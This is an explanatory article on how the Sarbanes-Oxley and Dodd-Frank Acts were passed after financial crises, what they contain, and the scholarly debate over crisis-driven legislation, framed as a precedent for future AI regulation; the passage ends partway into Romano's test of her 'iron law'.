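# Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank as precedents for AI regulation passed after a crisis

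## Two financial crises and the laws that followed, 2001–2010

The United States Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate accounting, in 2002 after accounting frauds at two large companies, Enron and WorldCom. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on finance, in 2010 after the financial crisis of 2008. Both are examples of crisis-driven legislation, which a legislature passes during or soon after a crisis and presents as the answer to it.

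Writers on AI policy cite Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank as precedents. An AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, may one day force legislators to act quickly. Finance scholars have argued for twenty years over whether laws written under that kind of pressure are any good. Some think they are usually bad. Others think these two worked, or that the trouble came later, when politicians weakened them. Knowing how each law passed and what it contains helps in judging between these views.

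### How a crisis opens the way for a law

Much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which examines why Congress takes up some problems and not others. In Kingdon's terms, a focusing event is a sudden, visible shock that puts a problem on the political agenda. It can open a policy window, a short period in which a law that was politically impossible can pass. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that promotes a ready-made proposal and, when a window opens, attaches it to a problem that is often newer than the proposal.

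The law professor Roberta Romano applied these ideas to Enron in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), which is both an attack on the law and a detailed history of its passage. Besides a focusing event, she took two conditions from Kingdon: a shift in the national mood and a turnover of elected officials. No turnover preceded Sarbanes-Oxley, but the mood had certainly shifted. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with high confidence in big business fell from 28% in June 2001 to 20% a year later. Between January and July 2002, the main evening news programs ran 471 stories about corporate scandals, against 52 in the same months of 2001.

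Romano's example of a policy entrepreneur is Arthur Levitt, who until early 2001 chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets. Levitt had tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. The accountants opposed him with support from both parties in Congress, and in 2000 he settled for a weaker rule. Less than two years later, Enron failed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Democrats in Congress then sought advice from Levitt, who had a proposal ready, and from his former chief accountant.

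A law passed after a crisis may have little to do with what caused it. Romano's example is a campaign finance law that had stalled before the Enron scandal and passed in 2002 because of it, although Enron's political donations had nothing to do with the company's collapse.

### Enron, WorldCom and the votes of July 2002

In the fall of 2001, Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, issued a restatement, which is a correction of accounts already published. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2, and the House Financial Services Committee held its first hearing on the company that month.

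The committee's Republican chairman, Michael Oxley, had a bill by February. The House passed it 334 to 90 on April 24, 2002, after a single day of debate. According to Oxley's speech in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 3763, Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), 119 Democrats voted for it. The bill was fairly mild. It created a new overseer for auditors but let the SEC decide how to set it up, and it added only two services to the list that auditors could not sell to their clients. A tougher Democratic version, which would have made executives certify their companies' accounts, lost 202 to 219.

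The legislation then stalled in the Senate. Democrats controlled the chamber by one vote, and Paul Sarbanes, who chaired its Banking Committee, needed Republican support to pass anything. He held ten hearings in March. By Romano's account, it took him until the end of May to write a draft that every Democrat on the committee could accept, and about another month to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the only certified public accountant in the Senate. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, filed 77 of the 123 amendments that held the bill up. The committee eventually approved it by 17 to 4, but the majority leader, Tom Daschle, could hope at best for a vote sometime after the August recess, and six months after Enron the policy window seemed to be closing.

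On June 26, news broke that WorldCom, a telecommunications company, had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Daschle predicted eighty votes for the bill and moved it up to July. Gramm, who had thought the frenzy was over, stopped trying to block it. The Senate began debate on July 8. So many senators wanted to add amendments that the Republican leadership, which had opposed the bill in committee, pressed for cloture, a vote that limits further debate to thirty hours and bars unrelated amendments. Republicans said they would get a better bill when the House and Senate reconciled their versions.

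The Senate passed its version 97 to 0 on July 15, prompted by the revelation of WorldCom's fraud. The official record shows that the vote came before the company filed for bankruptcy on July 21, though Romano's article places the Senate's action after the filing. A falling stock market added to the pressure. On July 23 the S&P 500 closed more than a third below its level a year earlier, and negotiators from the two chambers finished their work the next day.

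Both chambers passed the final text on July 25. The House vote was 423 to 3, and ProPublica's *House Vote 348* lists all three opponents as Republicans. The Congressional Record's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) gives the Senate vote as 99 to 0. Gramm listed his objections but voted yes, telling colleagues that in such a climate "literally anything could have passed." President George W. Bush signed the Act on July 30.

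The WorldCom news seems to have changed votes on Sarbanes-Oxley more than it changed the bill's text. Senator Sarbanes told the Senate that the final text closely followed the Senate bill in all its central provisions, and his committee had agreed on most of those before the news broke. The additions on the Senate floor were a ban on loans to executives and heavier criminal penalties.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

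The Act covers companies registered with the SEC, 16,254 of them by Gramm's count, but not private companies. Its centerpiece is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a five-member body that supervises the firms that audit public companies. Before 2002 the profession largely supervised itself. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards and punishes firms that break them, according to the summary in Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 854*. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and the rest at least every three years. No more than two board members may be certified public accountants, and Enzi made allowing even two a condition of his support for the bill.

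Other provisions deal with the relationship between a company and its auditor. Every public company must have an audit committee made up of independent directors, who are board members with no other ties to the company that could sway them. The committee, not management, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The auditor may not sell the same client any of nine kinds of service, including internal auditing and the design of financial information systems, unless the oversight board grants an exemption. Other consulting work needs the audit committee's approval. Sarbanes told the Senate that consulting fees had grown far larger than audit fees, which gave auditors a reason to go easy on clients that also bought their advice.

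The Act also bans companies from lending money to their own executives and directors, except for ordinary consumer credit offered to the public on the same terms. Oxley's bill and the Senate committee's draft would have only required companies to disclose such loans, so that shareholders could object. An amendment on the Senate floor replaced the disclosure requirement with a ban. The ban is a corporate governance mandate, a rule about how a company must run itself rather than what it must disclose. Federal securities law had mostly kept to disclosure and left corporate governance to state law. The Act's governance mandates are the part that Romano attacks.

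Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify personally that each periodic report contains no material falsehood or omission and fairly presents the company's finances. A separate criminal provision, Section 906, sets a maximum of ten years in prison for an executive who knowingly certifies a false report, and twenty if the act is willful. Bush had already proposed something similar to certification in a ten-point plan in March 2002, and on June 27, the day after the WorldCom news, the SEC ordered the largest companies to file sworn statements about their accounts.

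Section 404 deals with internal controls, a company's procedures for keeping its accounts accurate. One example is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. Each year management must state that it is responsible for these controls and report on how well they work. The outside auditor then checks and reports on management's assessment. The auditor therefore examines the procedures that produce the figures as well as the figures themselves.

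### From Lehman Brothers to Dodd-Frank

The second crisis was much bigger. Banks and investors had bet heavily on American home loans, many to borrowers who could not repay them, and when house prices fell, the losses spread through the financial system. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Within weeks, Congress authorized a $700 billion program to prop up the banks and left new rules for later.

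In November 2008 voters elected Barack Obama and enlarged the Democratic majorities in both chambers. There had been no such turnover of officials in 2002. House committees spent much of 2009 on separate bills, and on December 2 Barney Frank, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, introduced a bill combining them. The House passed it on December 11 by 223 votes to 202 (House of Representatives, 2009). No Republican voted for it.

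The Senate passed its own version on May 20, 2010, by 59 to 39 (wtfvote.us, *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*). Frank then presided over more than seven days of televised negotiations between the chambers. The International Law Office (2010) reported that the negotiators thought they had finished but had to meet again on June 29, because some legislators objected to a "bank tax" that would have covered the law's estimated $22 billion cost over ten years. The negotiators found another source of money. A few objections were enough to reopen the deal because opponents in the Senate could block a bill that lacked 60 votes.

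The House approved the final text of Dodd-Frank by 237 to 192 on June 30, 2010, and the Senate approved it by 60 to 39 on July 15, as Courthouse News reported when Obama signed the law on July 21. Three Republicans in each chamber voted yes. Dennis Kelleher, a Senate aide at the time who now runs Better Markets, a group that campaigns for strict financial regulation, later called the majority a bipartisan supermajority (Kelleher (2025), in *Testimony of Dennis M. Kelleher*). That description is generous, because it only just fits the Senate vote, and in the House the law got 55% of the votes, nearly all from Democrats.

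### What Dodd-Frank contains

The Dodd-Frank Act's official title includes the aim of ending "too big to fail", the situation in which a government must rescue a bank because its collapse would cause others to fail. Several of the Act's main parts address that problem.

Dodd-Frank created a new committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Before 2008, each agency watched its own kind of firm, and none was responsible for monitoring systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm will spread to the whole system. According to the summary in LegiScan's *US HB4173*, the council brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary and must identify such risks. It can also place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

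Dodd-Frank put the largest banks, at first those with $50 billion or more in assets, under stricter supervision. They must hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else has to pay. They also undergo stress tests, in which regulators describe an imaginary recession, with rising unemployment and falling house prices, and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end.

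If a large firm fails anyway, the Act provides a way to wind it up. In 2008 the government had to choose between ordinary bankruptcy, which set off a panic in Lehman's case, and a rescue at public expense. The new procedure lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures bank deposits, take over the firm, keep its essential operations going and close the rest, while shareholders and creditors bear the losses. Large banks must also write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure.

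Dodd-Frank brought most of the derivatives market under federal regulation. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. Before the crisis, firms mostly traded these contracts privately, and nobody had a full picture of who owed what to whom. Many of the contracts must now go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects a deposit from each. If one side fails, the clearing house uses those deposits and its own reserves to cover the loss, so the failure is less likely to bring down the other side.

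The Volcker rule, named after the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, bars banks from proprietary trading (speculating in securities for their own profit). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over from several agencies the job of writing and enforcing rules for mortgages, credit cards and other products that banks and lenders sell to households.

Dodd-Frank also included proposals that predated the crisis. One provision let the SEC write a rule giving shareholders space on the company's ballot for their own board candidates. Romano notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that the rule had been in the making for well over a decade.

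### The two timetables

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| First shock | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2, 2001 | Lehman's bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 |
| House passes its bill | April 24, 2002 (334–90) | December 11, 2009 (223–202) |
| Senate passes its bill | July 15, 2002 (97–0) | May 20, 2010 (59–39) |
| Final House vote | July 25, 2002 (423–3) | June 30, 2010 (237–192) |
| Final Senate vote | July 25, 2002 (99–0) | July 15, 2010 (60–39) |
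| Signature | July 30, 2002 | July 21, 2010 |
| Days from first shock to signature | 240 | 674 |

Critics call both laws rushed, but the word must mean something different for each. Sarbanes-Oxley became law 34 days after the WorldCom news, and the Senate debated it for about a week. But Congress had eight months after Enron, and the Senate committee spent much of that time bargaining over the text. Congress hurried at the end, when few members of either party were willing to be seen voting no.

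Dodd-Frank took more than 22 months, and its opponents felt free to vote against it throughout. The case for calling it rushed could rest instead on how little legislators knew or how much they left for later. In 2009 Congress set up a commission to investigate the causes of the crisis, but the commission published its report in January 2011, six months after Obama had signed the law. Dodd-Frank also relies heavily on delegated rulemaking, in which a legislature instructs an agency to write the detailed rules. By Romano's count, it called for about 400 of them.

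## Romano's critique of Sarbanes-Oxley and what the law did, 2005–2026

In her 2005 critique of Sarbanes-Oxley, Roberta Romano argued that policy entrepreneurs had promoted the law's corporate governance mandates for years before Enron gave them an opening. Finance and accounting researchers had already studied some of the mandated practices, and she read the results as suggesting that making them compulsory would do investors little good. By her account, Congress never looked at that research.

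Romano's first claim is a weaker criticism of the law than it seems, because she says herself that national reforms usually recombine ideas that have circulated for years. Her history also fits some mandates better than others. Reformers had long pressed for independent audit committees and for a ban on auditors' consulting work, but the ban on executive loans had played no part in recent policy debates. Her critique therefore depends mostly on the evidence.

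That evidence covers four mandates: independent audit committees, the ban on auditors providing non-audit services to the companies they audit, the ban on loans to executives, and the certification of accounts. Romano sets aside the new oversight board for auditors, because it does not regulate the companies themselves, and the disclosure rules, because they are ordinary federal securities law. She mentions Section 404, on internal controls, only briefly alongside certification, although it soon became the most expensive and most disputed part of the Act.

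Romano therefore did not apply "quack" to the whole law, though others have used the word that way. The Cato Institute's post *Ten Years of Quack Corporate Governance* (2012) quotes her as saying that the Act's provisions bear "absolutely no relation" to the cause of Enron's failure. She wrote "minimal or absolutely no relation", and was referring to the governance proposals.

### The studies behind the word "quack"

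The stock exchanges had required fully independent audit committees since 1999, with some exemptions that the SEC removed after the Act passed. Romano collected 16 studies of such committees. Four measured company performance, and the rest mainly checked for signs of bad accounting, such as fraud, restatements and "abnormal accruals". Accruals are revenues and expenses that a company records before or after the cash moves. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals should be and treat a large departure from the estimate as a sign that managers have manipulated profits.

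Ten of the 16 studies found no gain from full independence, and one gave inconsistent results. Five found a gain, but Romano considers three of those unreliable because of flawed methods. A few studies found that a director with financial expertise helps, but the Act only requires a company to disclose whether it has one.

She had more evidence on auditors' other services. If consulting fees buy an auditor's leniency, companies that pay their auditors heavily for other work should have worse accounts. Of 25 studies that tested this, 15 found no link between the fees and the quality of the audit, one found no link for the Big Five accounting firms, which audited nearly all large public companies, and three found that audits improved. So 19 of the studies did not support the ban. Five found worse audits, and one found them in only one version of its model. The findings of the best-known study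 supporting the ban, by Richard Frankel and colleagues, did not hold up when other researchers refined its methods.

Congress also had access to a field study of 126 audits by the eight largest firms, published in 2000 by a panel that the accounting profession had set up at Arthur Levitt's request. In 37 of the audits, the auditor had also sold the client non-audit services other than tax work. The reviewers found no case in which these services had harmed the audit, and thought they had helped it in about a quarter of the 37.

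The evidence on the other two mandates was thin. For the ban on loans, Romano had one study, which showed that when a company lent an executive the money to buy 100 shares, the executive's holding rose by about eight shares on average. She calls the ban "self-evidently a public policy error", but this finding is weak support for so strong a claim, especially as the study did not test whether a cheaper incentive would have worked. For certification, she had two studies of how share prices reacted to the SEC's order of June 2002. One found no effect, and the other found a positive effect for banks that certified early. Romano accepts that these studies do not support a firm conclusion.

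### What a count of studies can show

A study may find no statistically significant effect because there isn't one, or because its sample was too small or its measures too crude to detect one. A simple count of results does not distinguish between these cases.

Romano suggests that the few favorable results on audit committees could be flukes, since about 5% of tests will show an effect where none exists. In 16 studies, that would produce roughly one false positive. She found five favorable results, or two after discarding three she distrusted. Chance explains two much better than five, so her suggestion depends heavily on whether she was right to discard the other three.

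Romano herself raises a more serious caveat about self-selection, which is that these studies mostly compare companies that chose their own arrangements. A well-run company may choose expert directors, who then get credit for good management that was already there. Romano says such selection would strengthen the case against the mandates, and she is right about the favorable results.

But selection can also hide a benefit. Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, describes a study of 934 large American firms in which the less profitable ones tended to add independent directors. That pattern could make independence look useless even if it helped. He also cites an argument from research on Japanese boards that if competition has already pushed each company toward the board that suits it, comparing companies will show no effect, however much boards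 matter. Selection therefore weakens the studies that found no effect as well. Neither group of studies shows how a legal requirement affects companies that would not have complied voluntarily.

The charge that Congress ignored the research should also be narrowed. In the abstract of her earlier working paper, Romano said that the literature was available when Congress was legislating. In the published article, she concedes that much of it was not, and claims only that the findings on audit committees and consulting should have made legislators hesitate. Thirteen of the 25 studies on auditors' services are dated 2003 or 2004, although several of the later papers she cites had already circulated as drafts.

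### Three replies

Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, disputed both Romano's claim that Congress had done substantial harm by legislating in haste and her reading of the studies. The second objection matters more. If Romano misread the research, her case largely fails, because an old proposal that Congress passes in a hurry can still be a good one.

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, asks why the attacks on the Act were so quick and fierce. He concedes that Congress rushed and that the drafting was uneven. But he argues that critics reacted this way because the Act conflicted with the view, influential among corporate law scholars, that a company is a "nexus of contracts", a set of private bargains between shareholders, managers and others. Many of these scholars also believe that American states, competing to attract companies, gradually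 arrive at the rules investors want. On that view, a federal mandate mostly interferes with that process.

Brown's description fits Romano's main recommendation, which was to make the four mandates optional. It does not undermine her evidence, because she could favor a theory and still count the studies correctly. Brown thought the Act had improved corporate governance, but he said only that there was not yet definitive data on whether the costs of some provisions outweighed the benefits.

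Clark accepts Romano's survey. He considers several defenses of the consulting ban and finds them feeble, including the clever argument that an auditor might go easy on a client to win future consulting work. Data on fees already paid would miss this effect.

Clark disagrees with Romano about what anyone can expect of legislators. He thinks major reform usually needs a "bandwagon" of public anger, and so passes before the evidence is in. He also thinks reformers cannot count on Congress to repair the law later, when the public has lost interest and new groups have a stake in the rules. He would therefore have the original law require regulators to study the effects of each major provision and then, on a fixed timetable, confirm, change or drop it. Sarbanes-Oxley ordered studies of several topics, but not of its own main requirements.

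Clark's harshest criticism was of Section 404, which Romano had barely discussed. The SEC had predicted that compliance would cost $91,000 per company, but the average in a March 2005 survey of 217 companies was $4.36 million, 48 times as much. Clark doubted that the money would prevent another Enron. Internal controls are good at stopping an employee from inventing a supplier and paying it, but the major frauds of 2001 and 2002 depended on false accounting judgments by people near the top. He cited a 2004 survey by an association of fraud examiners, in which internal controls had detected only 8.2% of frauds that cost $1 million or more, while tips had exposed 42.6%. He admitted that these figures leave out any fraud that controls deterred.

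### Share prices and the $75 million line

Researchers can estimate how investors valued a law with an event study, which compares how share prices moved on days when news about the law came out with how they would probably have moved otherwise. This comparison is difficult for Sarbanes-Oxley because the law covered nearly every listed American company at once. In *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2007), Ivy Zhang used foreign companies that did not trade in the United States as her benchmark and found that American shares did significantly worse around the key dates. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Cunningham cites returns of −13% to −15% during the Act's passage.

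It is hard to believe that investors' view of the law caused losses of that size. The American stock market was worth more than $10 trillion, so the losses would come to over a trillion dollars, while the highest estimate of compliance costs that Clark quotes is $35 billion for the first year. WorldCom also went bankrupt in July 2002, and news of fraud at American companies would naturally hurt American shares more than foreign ones. Romano had good reason to welcome evidence that investors disliked the Act, but in 2005 she judged the event studies then available inconsistent and attributed the falling prices to the general state of the market.

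The SEC made a better comparison possible by letting companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares delay complying with Section 404. Companies just above that threshold differed little from those just below it, except that they had to comply. Peter Iliev compared the two groups in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). As Cunningham notes, the companies that had to comply had smaller accruals, including the discretionary kind that managers can most easily manipulate, meaning they reported their profits more cautiously. But compliance was expensive, and Iliev found that on balance it reduced the market value of small firms.

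Iliev's work is good evidence that Section 404 changes what companies report and that it can leave a small company's shareholders worse off. The companies above and below the threshold may not be perfectly comparable, since a company can stay under it by buying back its own shares. His result also can't be extended to a company the size of Enron, for which the cost of compliance is trivial and a fraud does far more damage. Nor does it measure the effect of most of the Act, because the oversight board, the audit committee rules and certification applied to both groups.

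### Why the costs are clearer than the benefits

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and could not determine whether the Act had done more good than harm. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. Financial reporting seemed to improve after 2002, but the research could not establish that the Act caused the improvement. In surveys, executives and investors did not consider the law a significant problem and thought it might have brought net benefits.

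The consulting ban coincided with a drop in non-audit services' share of the fees that companies paid their auditors, from about 51% in 2002 to about 21% in 2005. It is harder to say whether the audits got better.

Coates and Srinivasan think estimating the Act's benefits or indirect costs is at least ten times harder than estimating its direct costs. A company knows what it pays its auditor, but to put a value on prevention, a researcher has to know how many frauds there would have been without the law. The stock exchanges also tightened their own rules at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the Act's effect.

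The problem is worse because very large frauds are rare. Companies in a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG budgeted an average of $1.6 million a year for compliance. If each of the 3,142 companies whose auditors reported on internal controls in 2020 spent that much, the total would be about $5 billion a year. The law could then pay for itself by preventing one $25 billion loss every five years, and two decades of data would probably not show whether it had.

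### Restatements and compliance bills

In his June 2025 testimony, Cunningham argued that Section 404 had taught companies to document their controls instead of improving their accounts. Restatements peaked at 1,788 in 2006, declined, and then rose to 479 in 2024, over 25% more than in 2020. He takes this as a sign that the Act has not materially reduced errors.

The same numbers can be read more favorably to the Act. The peak came soon after auditors began testing controls in 2004, and closer inspection uncovers old mistakes. The 2024 figure is also 73% below the peak, a larger drop than the roughly 40% fall in the number of public companies since the Act.

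Cunningham has better evidence that the reports on internal controls give poor warning. He cites a study of serious restatements between 2013 and 2022 by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. Only 8% to 26% of the control reports issued before a restatement had mentioned the problem, depending on the year. Of the reports issued afterwards, 50% to 60% reported a weakness in most years. These figures don't show how many companies fixed a weakness before it caused an error, because those companies had nothing to restate.

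Cunningham thinks that making executives certify their company's accounts improves the accounts more than auditing internal controls does, because executives are usually the ones who commit the fraud. He cites a 2023 study that found gains from certification but none from Section 404. This counts against Romano's critique, because certification is one of the four mandates she wanted to make optional.

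Compliance still costs small companies the most relative to their size. By Cunningham's figures, companies with more than $10 billion of traded shares spend about $2 million a year, while those with less than $1 billion spend about $1 million. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, also found in 2025 that larger companies pay more but that compliance is more burdensome for smaller ones.

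Cunningham also blames the Act, in part, for the fall in the number of public companies from about 6,500 to about 4,000, along with other causes such as mergers and the growth of private lending. Brown points out in *Jonathan Macey and SOX* that the decline in companies going public began before Congress passed the Act. Coates and Srinivasan found the evidence on this question unclear.

### How Congress and regulators revised the Act

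Nearly all the later changes eased one requirement, the outside auditor's report on internal controls.

| Year | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Oversight board and SEC | A looser auditing standard replaced the one from 2004 and let auditors concentrate on the main risks |
| 2010 | Congress, in Dodd-Frank | Companies below the $75 million line, which the SEC had repeatedly given more time, became permanently exempt |
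| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | Most newly public companies became exempt for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Smaller companies with revenues under $100 million became exempt |

Most companies that answered a later SEC survey said the 2007 changes had cut their costs by 25% or more. Coates and Srinivasan argue that the original Act deserves some credit for these savings, because Congress had given the oversight board the power to relax its initial rules. By 2020, managers of 6,205 companies were reporting on their controls, and only about half of those companies also needed an auditor's report.

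The two sponsors disagreed about such relief. Sarbanes opposed any revision that would exempt 80% of companies, according to Institutional Investor's *Sarbanes SOX It to Critics of His Act*. Oxley told a conference in London that, given another chance, he would have given small and medium-sized companies more flexibility, according to Mises Wire's *Oxley*.

The oversight board has survived two attempts to get rid of it. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected most of a constitutional challenge and only made it easier for the SEC to remove the board's members. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes. The version that President Trump signed on July 4 left it out.

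Cunningham's hearing, nine days before the signing, had considered two narrower drafts. One would exempt more low-revenue companies from the auditor's report, and the other would relax the independence rules for audits done before a company goes public. Neither would repeal any of the four mandates Romano attacked, all of which are still law.

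## The dispute over Dodd-Frank, 2010–2026

After Congress passed Dodd-Frank, Roberta Romano expanded her criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley into a general theory she calls the iron law of financial regulation. She argues that Congress enacts major financial laws in crises, when it knows too little, and then finds them hard to change.

Romano's simplest evidence against Dodd-Frank is its length. In *Regulating in the Dark*, she counts 848 pages, compared with 66 for Sarbanes-Oxley and 31 for the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Length is a crude measure, though, because Dodd-Frank combined several bills on subjects from derivatives to credit cards.

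Agencies were slow to write the rules that Dodd-Frank required. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) reports that after four years they had finished 52% of the 398 rules and had not yet proposed 24%. All 280 of the law's deadlines had passed by then, and the agencies had missed 45% of them.

### How the iron law works

In the first step of Romano's account, legislators facing an angry public have to act before anyone knows what went wrong. Romano's essay *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass*, in The Regulatory Review, cites Robert Kaiser's eyewitness account of the law's passage. According to Kaiser, Barney Frank opposed a commission on the causes of the crisis as a "distraction" and accepted it only once he was sure it would finish after Congress had legislated.

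Legislators in a hurry adopt remedies that already exist. According to Romano, Congress took Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley from a 1991 law on bank examinations, and nobody analyzed whether it would suit public companies of every size. Some of Dodd-Frank's ready-made provisions had nothing to do with the financial crisis, such as rules that make companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals" and the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Yet the law did not deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that had failed in 2008.

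Next, Congress leaves the details to agencies. Romano doubts that it did so for the sensible reason of gathering information, because the timetable was impossible. Agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. She prefers an explanation from political science, that delegation lets legislators take credit for acting and blame the agency if a rule fails. Even a rule with long preparation could fail, as in 2011, when a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rule on shareholders' board candidates because the agency had not properly weighed the rule's costs and benefits.

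Finally, the law becomes hard to revise. Both chambers of Congress and the president normally have to agree to a change, and large firms that have paid to comply may not want one. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

Romano's own comparison with the Basel accords, international agreements on bank capital, suggests that crises are not the root of the problem. Experts negotiate these accords, usually over several years and with little press attention. She thinks they failed too, because they required little capital against mortgages and government bonds and so encouraged banks everywhere to buy the same assets. If slow, expert rulemaking also fails, haste can't be the main explanation. Romano puts most of the blame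 on financial markets that change faster than regulators can understand them, which is a reason to review all financial rules, including those written in calm times.

### Six provisions on corporate governance

In his paper *Dodd-Frank*, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge (2011) extended the "quack" label to six of the new law's provisions. They cover advisory shareholder votes on executive pay, independent pay committees, disclosure of pay, recovery of pay from executives, shareholder nominations of board candidates, and disclosure of whether one person is both chief executive and chairman. Bainbridge says that most of the Act deals with other subjects, so his criticism doesn't extend to its rules on bank capital or derivatives.

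He lists eight marks of a quack law. Seven describe the law's origins, such as a crisis, populist anger, or an interest group with an old proposal, and only the eighth concerns evidence that the rule works. A good federal law on corporate governance could easily have most of these marks if Congress passed it after a crash.

Bainbridge's evidence is strongest on whether to separate the roles of chief executive and chairman. He quotes a review of at least 34 studies that found no clear advantage in splitting them. But Dodd-Frank only requires companies to explain their choice, which Bainbridge objects to because it may shame them into changing. An earlier Senate bill would have required the split, so even in a crisis its sponsors got much less than they asked for.

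### A law with an expiry date

Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. She would set that date five or six years after passage, when researchers should better understand both the crisis and the law. The original statute would set the criteria for judging it. For Dodd-Frank, the criteria might include whether banks had become safer and whether loans to small businesses had become more expensive.

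A panel of independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would then recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If congressional committees did not act on the recommendation within a fixed period, it would go automatically to a vote of the full House and Senate.

Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, defend the idea by comparing the revision of rules to the mutation and recombination that help species adapt to changing environments. The comparison supports regular revision, but it doesn't do much to show whether Congress would choose well, since a useful rule with powerful opponents might not survive the vote.

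The main objection to sunset clauses is that financial firms would capture the review and use it as a second chance to kill rules they had failed to stop. The law professor John Coffee made this objection. Romano, who answers his 2012 article on Dodd-Frank at length, sees the second chance as a benefit. She argues that firms would have less reason to fight every rule at the start and would make their case later in public hearings, with better evidence available.

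Her reply underrates the effect of making a law expire when Congress can't agree on it. Under a six-year clause, Dodd-Frank would have expired in July 2016, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed the law, controlled both chambers. They needed President Obama's signature to repeal it. The automatic vote would have forced Congress to decide on renewal, but Republicans could have let the law expire without his signature by voting no.

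Romano notes that 35 states adopted sunset reviews for their agencies in the late 1970s and closed no major ones. She also cites the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator that Congress has to reauthorize periodically and has never abolished. Neither example is close to Dodd-Frank. She acknowledges that the research on the states is limited and mostly qualitative, and the commission stayed open after its authorization lapsed in 2013 because Congress kept funding it each year.

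A sunset could also encourage firms to delay rules they oppose. Romano suggests that if an agency hasn't finished a rule by the time of the review, legislators may reasonably infer that the rule was a bad idea. But she also says that intensive lobbying slowed the rules down, so a firm could try to discredit a rule by prolonging the work on it. Romano would, however, allow Congress to postpone the review of unfinished rules.

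### Coffee's reply and the case for stronger laws

Coffee thinks the greater danger is too little regulation. In his view, reformers can overcome the financial industry only after a crash, when the public is paying attention. Later the public loses interest, and the industry gradually weakens the law. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

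Romano answers that investors have organized allies in normal times too, including unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers, and that businesses often disagree among themselves. She notes that nine of the 15 largest campaign donors between 1989 and 2014 were unions and only three were corporations. The donor ranking is weak evidence about financial rules, because unions give money for many other reasons. Romano makes the same criticism of a study Coffee cites that used total lobbying spending.

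She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself by saying both that agencies weaken good rules and that they repair bad ones. Both claims can be true, because industry pressure may loosen rules in general, which helps when a rule is too strict and does harm when it isn't.

*Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) explained more fully why Congress would do too little. A rule against financial crises imposes costs now, on a few large firms that will fight it. Its benefits are spread across the public, may arrive decades later, and are hard to trace because nobody can observe a crisis that was prevented. The Senate's 60-vote requirement makes such a rule even harder to pass, and Dodd-Frank received exactly 60 votes.

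Their example of lawmaking in calm times is a 2000 law that deregulated most derivatives. Its exemption for energy derivatives became known as the "Enron loophole". Enron had lobbied for the exemption and contributed to Senator Phil Gramm, who promoted it and whose wife sat on the company's board. Two years later, Gramm led the opposition to Sarbanes-Oxley in the Senate committee.

Gould and Van Loo therefore reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Romano's. They want Congress to use its rare opportunities to pass laws that update automatically, give agencies broad powers over unforeseen threats, and set minimum standards that agencies can raise but not lower. They explain why strict laws are hard to pass but don't show that the laws Congress does pass are good, and a badly designed minimum would be hard to correct.

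### Does panic explain financial laws?

Romano tested part of the iron law on 25 important banking laws from a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation list, all enacted between 1927 and 2010. She classified ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. By her estimates, the odds of Congress passing an important banking law were nearly four times as high in those years as in others.

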